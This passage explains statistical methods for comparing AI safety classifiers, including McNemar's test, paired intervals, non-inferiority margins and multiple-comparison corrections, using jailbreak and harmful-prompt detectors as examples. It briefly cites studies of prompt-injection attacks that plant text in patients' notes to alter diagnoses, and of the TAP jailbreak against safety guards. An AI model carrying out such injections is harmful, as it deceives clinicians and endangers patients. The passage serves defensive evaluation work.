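A's true lead is smallest if A's true rate is near its lower limit and B's is near its upper limit. Both are unlikely to happen at once, so the formula squares the distance from each observed rate to its limit, adds the squares and takes the square root. Checking whether the two classifiers' intervals overlap amounts to adding the distances directly. Here the square roots are 7.9 points for the lower limit and 8.3 for the upper, and the interval for A's lead runs from −0.9 to 15.3 points.

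The interval includes zero, so the test doesn't establish that A is better. But it also includes a 15-point lead for A, and most of it lies on A's side of zero.

### Shared prompts: McNemar's test

A and B actually took the same test. Suppose their results compare as follows.

| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A detects** | 86 | 9 |
| **A misses** | 2 | 3 |

Classifiers A and B agree on 89 prompts, so the evidence about which is better comes only from the 11 discordant prompts, which one classifier catches and the other misses. If A and B have the same true detection rate, each discordant prompt is equally likely to favour either one. McNemar's exact test therefore gives the probability that 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 2.

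The one-sided p-value is the probability that a particular side gets two or fewer, which is (1 + 11 + 55)/2,048, or 0.033. Doubling it gives the two-sided p-value, 0.065. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code generation, prints this formula in full, so readers can check its results from the discordant counts alone.

The totals of 95 and 88 don't determine these counts. A missed five prompts, and B may have caught any number of them.

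| A's misses that B caught | B's misses that A caught | Exact two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.118 |
| 5 | 12 | 0.143 |

Two papers could thus report the same pair of scores even though one has good evidence that A is better and the other has little. A developer who publishes a comparison should print the two discordant counts. If only the totals are public, readers have to use a method for separate samples. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for comparing language models, does this when it has only the totals. When two classifiers tend to miss the same prompts, this method makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

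### Which version of McNemar's test

McNemar's test has several versions, and for A and B they disagree about significance at the 5% level.

| Version | Two-sided p-value for 9 against 2 |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.065 |
| Mid-p | 0.039 |
| Chi-squared, no continuity correction | 0.035 |
| Chi-squared, with continuity correction | 0.070 |

The exact test is conservative for the same reason as the Clopper–Pearson interval. With 11 discordant items, it rejects equality only if the split is 10 to 1 or more uneven, which has a probability of 1.2% if the classifiers are equally good. A split of 9 to 2 or more uneven has a probability of 6.5%, so rejecting at 9 to 2 would exceed the 5% limit. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, so it does reject at 9 to 2. Its error rate is above 5% with exactly 11 discordant items, but its average over the numbers of discordant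 items that could occur is closer to 5% than the exact test's.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated the error rates and power of the different versions of the test, and concluded that the mid-p and chi-squared versions are better than the exact one. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also notes that analysts often prefer mid-p for small and moderate samples.

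Software packages differ in which test they use. The evalci library uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items, so it would give a p-value of 0.065 for A and B. The evalstats package, by Arawjo, uses mid-p by default and would give 0.039. An author who tried both could choose which result to report, so the test plan should name the version. The exact test suits a certification, where someone needs a firm limit on wrong approvals, and mid-p is a reasonable default elsewhere. For A and B, all four p-values are between 0.03 and 0.07, and a careful reader would call that moderate evidence whether the reported value is above or below 0.05.

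### An interval for paired results

A p-value doesn't show how large A's lead might be. With n prompts, b that only A catches and c that only B catches, the observed difference is (b − c)/n. Its estimated standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which is 3.2 points here, compared with 3.9 points for separate prompts. The paired comparison is more precise because A and B tend to find the same prompts hard. If B had caught all five of A's misses, the standard error would have been 4.1 points, slightly larger than for separate prompts.

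Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives another Wald interval. Better methods exist, and their 95% intervals for A's lead are as follows.

| Method | Interval in points | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Tango | 0.6 to 14.6 | Keeps every difference that a score test would not reject, as Wilson does for one rate |
| Newcombe, paired | 0.2 to 14.6 | Adjusts the formula for separate prompts to allow for the correlation between A and B |
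| Bonett–Price | 0.1 to 13.7 | Adds one item to each discordant count and two to n, then uses the Wald formula |

All three intervals narrowly exclude zero, but the exact test gives a p-value above 0.05. The calculations are correct but use different approximations. When the hypothesised difference is zero, Tango's test is the chi-squared version of McNemar's test without a continuity correction, so Tango's interval agrees with that test's p-value of 0.035. An author who reports a Tango interval beside an exact p-value should warn readers that the two can disagree in close cases.

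A complete report might read: "On the same 100 harmful prompts, A detected nine that B missed, and B detected two that A missed. The difference is 7 percentage points (two-sided 95% Tango interval, 0.6 to 14.6)." Both the interval and the test assume that the prompts are independent, so a prompt set that includes reworded versions of one attack needs the adjustments described earlier.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

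If the discordant shares of 9% and 2% were the true ones, a paired test of 100 prompts would find a significant difference about 58% of the time, under the normal approximation. For an 80% chance, the number of prompts is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share discordant − difference²) / difference²

which comes to about 170. With separate prompts, each classifier would need about 245, or 490 in all.

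Planners often don't know the discordant share and guess the correlation between the two classifiers' results instead. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the two classifiers' true rates limit the possible correlation. For rates of 95% and 88%, the correlation must be between −0.08 and 0.62, so a planner's guess of 0.8 would be impossible. The paper also warns that, for small differences, planners get only about half the number of prompts they need if they calculate the sample size from a standard effect size for unpaired data and multiply it by one minus the correlation.

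### One-sided tests and mixed labels

The one-sided p-value of 0.033 is legitimate if the test was planned only to check whether A is better than B. For example, an operator who already uses B may have decided to switch only if A is shown to be better. The operator would then keep B after finding either that B is better or that there is no difference. The operator also has to choose the error rate in advance, since 0.033 is significant at the one-sided 5% level but not at the one-sided 2.5% level.

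A one-sided test isn't justified if the developer would have announced a result in either direction, or if it chose the direction after seeing that A scored higher. A developer who publishes both products' scores in a ranking will nearly always need a two-sided test.

Different labels on the two classifiers' limits can also mislead readers. The table shows A's apparent lead when a reader subtracts one Clopper–Pearson lower limit from the other.

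| Lower limits used | A | B | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% for both | 88.7% | 80.0% | 8.7 points |
| One-sided 95% for both | 89.8% | 81.3% | 8.5 points |
| One-sided for A, two-sided for B | 89.8% | 80.0% | 9.8 points |
| Two-sided for A, one-sided for B | 88.7% | 81.3% | 7.4 points |

A's lead looks 2.4 points larger in the third row than in the fourth, although both rows use the same data. A developer could get the third row by accident if it ran its own product through a script that returns one-sided bounds and copied a rival's two-sided interval from a paper. None of the four figures is a sound estimate of the difference, because subtracting lower limits ignores how uncertain each rate is.

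Mixed labels are less misleading to a reader who checks whether the intervals overlap. A's one-sided lower bound and B's two-sided upper bound separate when the rates are 3.6 standard errors apart. This gap is smaller than the 3.92 standard errors required with two-sided intervals, but still well above the 2.77 needed for significance.

### Claims of "no worse than"

Developers often want to show that a cheaper or faster classifier is no worse than the one it replaces, but failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that. If A and B had been tested on separate prompts, the difference would not have been significant, yet the interval would have been consistent with B's true detection rate being 15 points lower than A's. A smaller test would be even more likely to find no significant difference.

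Kearns tested attacks on an old medical workflow and a redesigned one. Some attacks planted text in patients' notes to change the reported diagnosis. They succeeded in 76.7% of 30 trials against the old workflow and 73.3% against the new one. Four attacks worked only against the old workflow and three only against the new one, which gives a p-value of 1.00. But the Bonett–Price interval runs from about 15 points worse to 21 points better for the new workflow, and it should be wider still because the same few scenarios were repeated across five models. The experiment was too small to tell whether the redesign helped against these attacks.

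A claim that a new classifier is "no worse than" the old one needs a margin, the largest loss the buyer will accept. Statisticians call the test of such a claim a non-inferiority test. It reverses the usual burden of proof, since the developer must reject the hypothesis that the new classifier is worse by the margin or more. The developer calculates a one-sided upper bound on the loss and checks that it is below the margin.

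Suppose a third classifier, C, also detects 95 of the 100 prompts. Three prompts are caught only by A and three only by C. The margin is 5 points. The two-sided 90% Tango interval for the difference is −4.7 to 4.7 points, and each end is a one-sided 95% bound, so C passes if the plan requires that bound. The two-sided 95% interval is −5.9 to 5.9 points, so C fails if the plan requires a one-sided 97.5% bound. "No worse than A, with 95% confidence" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a minimum detection rate stated with 95% confidence.

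An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions. The usual procedure runs two one-sided 5% tests, one for each direction, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval is inside the margins. Changing the interval's label from 90% to 95% would misreport the result.

*MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI tutoring in mathematics, labels its equivalence tests well. It reports 90% intervals and states its margins of 5 and 10 points, so readers can see how large a difference could still count as equivalent. In one comparison, the difference was 2.1 points, with an interval of −2.0 to 6.2, so the two conditions were equivalent at the 10-point margin but not at the 5-point margin.

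The margin must be set before the test. When detection rates are high, a margin that sounds small can allow many more missed attacks. If the old classifier detects 95% of attacks, for example, a 5-point margin lets the number of missed attacks double. A stricter margin requires more prompts. If the two classifiers are equally good and disagree on 6% of prompts, a one-sided 5% test needs about 150 prompts to have an 80% chance of success with a 5-point margin, and about 3,700 with a 1-point margin.

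### Simulations of two-model comparisons

Bowyer and colleagues extended their coverage simulations to comparisons between two models, again with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. In the first set, each model had a true accuracy drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and answered independently. Wald intervals for the difference fell far short of their nominal coverage in small tests. Bayesian intervals, with a flat prior for each model, had close to nominal coverage at every test size.

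The same simulations covered the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. The standard method for it, based on Fisher's exact test, guarantees its coverage, but its intervals were very wide. With three questions, 43.5% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions, 1.9% were.

For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues simulated two models' answers with a correlation that varied between simulations and was usually positive. All the non-Bayesian methods they tested fell well short of nominal coverage in small tests. A Bayesian model that included the correlation did best, and one that ignored it was a reasonable substitute.

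These results are less damaging to non-Bayesian statistics than they sound, because the non-Bayesian methods tested were Wald and bootstrap intervals. Bowyer and colleagues mention Newcombe's interval as a better method for separate samples but didn't simulate it because, they say, standard libraries lack it, though the Python library statsmodels does include it. The Bayesian model also assumed the structure that generated the data, as in the clustered simulations. When the two true accuracies were fixed and equal, the Bayesian and paired Wald intervals had very similar coverage, but the Bayesian method was more robust as the accuracies moved apart.

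Arawjo's simulations fill part of the gap by including lopsided cases, in which nearly all the discordant items favour one model, and comparisons at accuracies near 0% and 100%. The Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, gave fewer false positives and ran much faster. No bootstrap interval for paired pass-or-fail data reached nominal coverage, even with 100 items. The lopsided and extreme cases are more relevant to A and B than an average over all accuracies, because A and B are near the top of the scale and disagree on few prompts.

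The Bayesian approach can give the probability that A is better, which many readers want to know. With flat priors and separate prompts, this probability is about 96%.

### Detection rates at a fixed false positive rate

A's higher detection rate means little if A also flags more harmless prompts. Most classifiers give each prompt a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a prompt is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users. To compare classifiers fairly, developers often set each threshold to give the same false positive rate, say 1%, and then report detection rates.

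The threshold is an estimate. Suppose a developer runs A on 1,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that it flags 10 of them. The observed false positive rate is 1%, but in 95% of such calibrations the true rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. If the developer used 100 harmless prompts and A flagged one, the range would be 0.03% to 3.6%.

The effect on the detection rate depends on how the scores are distributed. If A's scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal curves of equal width, and A detects 95% at an actual false positive rate of 1%, then it detects about 92% at 0.5% and 97% at 1.7%. Including the error from the threshold raises A's standard error from 2.2 points to about 2.5. With only 100 harmless prompts, the threshold would contribute more error than the 100 harmful prompts do.

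Whether to include this error depends on the claim. An operator who will deploy one threshold can treat it as fixed. The ordinary interval for the detection rate then applies, as long as the developer didn't use the same harmful prompts to choose the threshold. The operator can estimate the false positive rate from fresh harmless prompts. But a claim that A detects 95% of harmful prompts "at a 1% false positive rate" is about a threshold nobody knows exactly, so its interval should be wider.

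When two classifiers are compared this way, both thresholds are uncertain. One solution is a bootstrap that redraws the harmless prompts, resets both thresholds, redraws the harmful prompts and recalculates the difference each time. Like other bootstraps, it works poorly for rates near 100%, so it needs far more than 100 prompts of each kind.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example of a threshold chosen from data. Their detector monitors a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble any known attack method. They chose the lowest threshold that kept two false-alarm rates within preset caps on validation data, without using any data from the unseen attacks. When they repeated the evaluation on a second data split, they kept the selection rule but recalculated the threshold.

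Both steps are good practice, and the second shows how much results change with the threshold. But the caps apply to the false-alarm rates observed in validation. Picking the lowest threshold that satisfies a cap tends to leave the observed rate just under it, so the true rate may well be above the cap.

### Comparing many classifiers

Ten classifiers make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and an analyst tests every pair at the 5% level, there is about a 63% chance that at least one pair will look significantly different. Selecting the classifier with the highest score also tends to overstate its true detection rate. If ten classifiers each have a true detection rate of 90% and each is tested on its own 100 prompts, there is a 45% chance that at least one detects 95 or more. The ordinary 95% interval for the top scorer doesn't account for this selection.

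The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the error rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. For 45 pairs, a p-value must be below 0.0011 to count as significant. Holm's method is never less powerful. It applies the Bonferroni limit to the smallest p-value, divides by 44 instead of 45 for the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Both methods keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%.

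Arawjo recommends methods that use more information about the comparisons. Shaffer's method uses the fact that A and B cannot both equal C if they differ from each other, which limits how many pairs can be truly equal at once. The Romano–Wolf method resamples the data to estimate how strongly the comparisons are correlated, which helps when all the classifiers are tested on the same items. Arawjo advises using it only with 30 or more items. For intervals, evalstats applies the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them together have 95% confidence. With three pairs, each interval has a level of 98.3%. The Wald interval for A's lead over B would then widen to −0.7 to 14.7 points, which includes zero. It should be labelled "simultaneous 95%", because a reader who took it for an ordinary 95% interval would think the test was less precise than it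 was.

Two papers from outside safety research show how to report corrections for multiple comparisons. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares language models on the same 1,664 questions, using exact two-sided McNemar tests with Holm's correction. *MRI-Eval* (2026) labels its intervals as two-sided 95% Wilson intervals and specifies which version of McNemar's test it uses. It applies a Bonferroni correction for nine question categories within each pair of models, but not across the pairs. Because the paper states this, readers can add the missing correction.

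### What recent safety papers compare

Kearns's paper contains both approaches. To compare the two workflows, it tests paired outcomes. Attacks through patients' notes succeeded 42% of the time against the old workflow and 25% against the new one. The Wilson intervals, 32.8% to 51.8% and 17.5% to 34.3%, overlap slightly, so a reader who relied on overlap would find no clear improvement. But 21 attacks worked only against the old workflow and 4 only against the new one, and the exact p-value is 0.0009. A test that ignored the pairing would have given about 0.01. (As an earlier section explained, the repeated scenarios weaken this evidence.)

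Kearns compares the five language models using separate intervals and cautions that several overlap. Attacks that altered network requests succeeded in 7 of 20 trials against GPT-5.4-mini and 15 of 20 against GPT-4.1-mini. The Wilson intervals for these two rates also overlap, at 18.1% to 56.7% and 53.1% to 88.8%, yet Newcombe's interval for the difference is 9 to 62 percentage points, which excludes zero. However, these are the lowest and highest rates among the five models, so the comparison should account for all ten possible pairs. A Bonferroni correction does this and raises the ordinary two-sided p-value from 0.011 to 0.11. Kearns was right to call the ranking only indicative, but because of the number of comparisons rather than the overlap. All five models faced the same 20 scenarios, so a paired test was possible here too.

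Other papers report only a rate for each system. In their main results, Choi and colleagues rank safety guards by their rates on the same 320 harmful prompts. Under an attack called TAP, the system answered 80 prompts (25.0%) with the guard WildGuard and 93 (29.1%) with GuardReasoner. These rates don't show how many prompts got past both guards, so the exact p-value could be 0.0002, if every prompt that got past WildGuard also got past GuardReasoner, or about 0.36, if the two guards had no failures in common.

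Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, summarise a much larger comparison by counting wins. Their defence for AI agents had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 columns of results and tied for the lowest in another 14. This consistency is more convincing than any single column, but the count treats a lead of one attack the same as a lead of fifty. The 79 columns also aren't independent, since they come from eight benchmarks and three model families. They also use 1,167 paired cases to study which parts of the defence matter. Discordant counts from cases like these would show how large and how certain each lead is.
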